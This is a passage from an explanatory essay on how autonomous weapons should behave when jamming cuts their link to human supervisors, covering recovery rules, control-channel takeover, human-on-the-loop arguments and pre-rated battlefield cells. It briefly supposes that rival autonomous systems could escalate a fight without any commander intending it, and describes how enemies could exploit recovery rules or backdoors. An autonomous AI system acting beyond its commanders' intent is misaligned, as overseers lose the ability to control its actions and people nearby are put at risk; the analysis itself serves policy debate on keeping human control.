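Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The weapon loses permission at the first serious failure and regains it only after lasting good evidence, independent confirmation, a new order or some combination of these. But if recovery takes 60 seconds of good evidence, an enemy who jams for 5 seconds in every minute can keep the weapon restricted indefinitely. Oktenli would therefore vary the recovery rule by mission, so that a defensive system under heavy attack has a different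 rule from a weapon circling near civilians.

An enemy could also take over the control channel instead of blocking it, and send forged orders or software updates. Blowers and colleagues list manual overrides and backdoors among the means of supervision, but anyone who learns how to access a backdoor can use it. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive treated such a takeover as a separate danger and required weapons to be robust against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties".

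Cutting the link would prevent attacks through it but leave other vulnerabilities. CSIS calls the tether to a human operator the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, makes nearly the opposite point, that false training data, misleading inputs and electronic attack can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness that an enemy can target. Both can be right, because a tethered machine is vulnerable through its radio and an independent one through its sensors and training. A machine that switches between the two modes is vulnerable in both ways, and also during the switch.

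### Keeping the connection or accepting its loss

Military writers still disagree about how much effort to put into keeping the communications link. QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, argues that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". Machines that coordinate among themselves could exploit an opening before the enemy's commanders had finished issuing orders, and could keep attacking when jamming cut their links.

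The essay still says commanders should set boundaries, time limits, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting. In one example, a commander lets machines attack armoured vehicles in a corridor but requires human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. If the link is down there, the confirmation can't arrive, so the machine is not allowed to attack. Even this argument for speed, then, does not let a machine decide for itself everywhere when it loses contact. The essay also acknowledges that two sides' autonomous systems could escalate a fight within minutes without any commander intending it.

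Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, a column for Real Clear Wire, defends keeping a human on the loop and calls the preference for it "more than a normative one". The preference does have practical grounds as well as moral ones. A supervisor can call off an attack when the situation changes, notice a decoy that the software missed and slow an escalation. But a supervisor can do none of this during jamming, so the system also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact.

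Schwencke's position does not follow from existing American policy, which has no general requirement for a human in the loop (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). McAuliffe (2026, *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*) fears that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely. That had not happened in Ukraine by June 2026, when people still flew the drones until the final approach, according to Valle (2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*). Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

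Good planning can also preserve more contact than the argument from jamming assumes. The Foreign Affairs essay describes an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 by Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade, reportedly the first offensive that used only uncrewed systems. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions, with drones overhead. People in separate places watched shared video and coordinated the machines by hand. The brigade lost no machines to jamming, and the essay credits careful planning and disciplined communications. One planned assault is weak evidence about a long battle in which the enemy has time to adapt, but it shows that whether people lose contact with their machines depends partly on preparation.

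A working link does not guarantee real supervision either. ARI warns that time pressure and people's tendency to trust machines turn on-the-loop supervision into rubber-stamping. Michael Carey, who accepts the loss of per-strike approval, agrees that an operator who approves targets in seconds is not exercising judgement. He would have commanders exercise it earlier, by dividing the battlefield into cells, rating the risk in each and setting how much autonomy a machine may use there and until when. The machine would carry this map and switch to its most restrictive mode when the time ran out. After a wrongful attack, investigators could find out who had rated the cell and whether the rating was right.

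Carey's scheme answers the second premise directly, because the map is an instruction the machine can still follow when communications are jammed. Its main problem is that the map goes out of date. If civilians enter an empty cell at random, once every five hours on average, there is an 18% chance that someone has entered within an hour of the rating and a 70% chance within six hours. Shorter time limits reduce the danger, but once the time runs out, the machine can't resume until it regains contact and receives a new rating.
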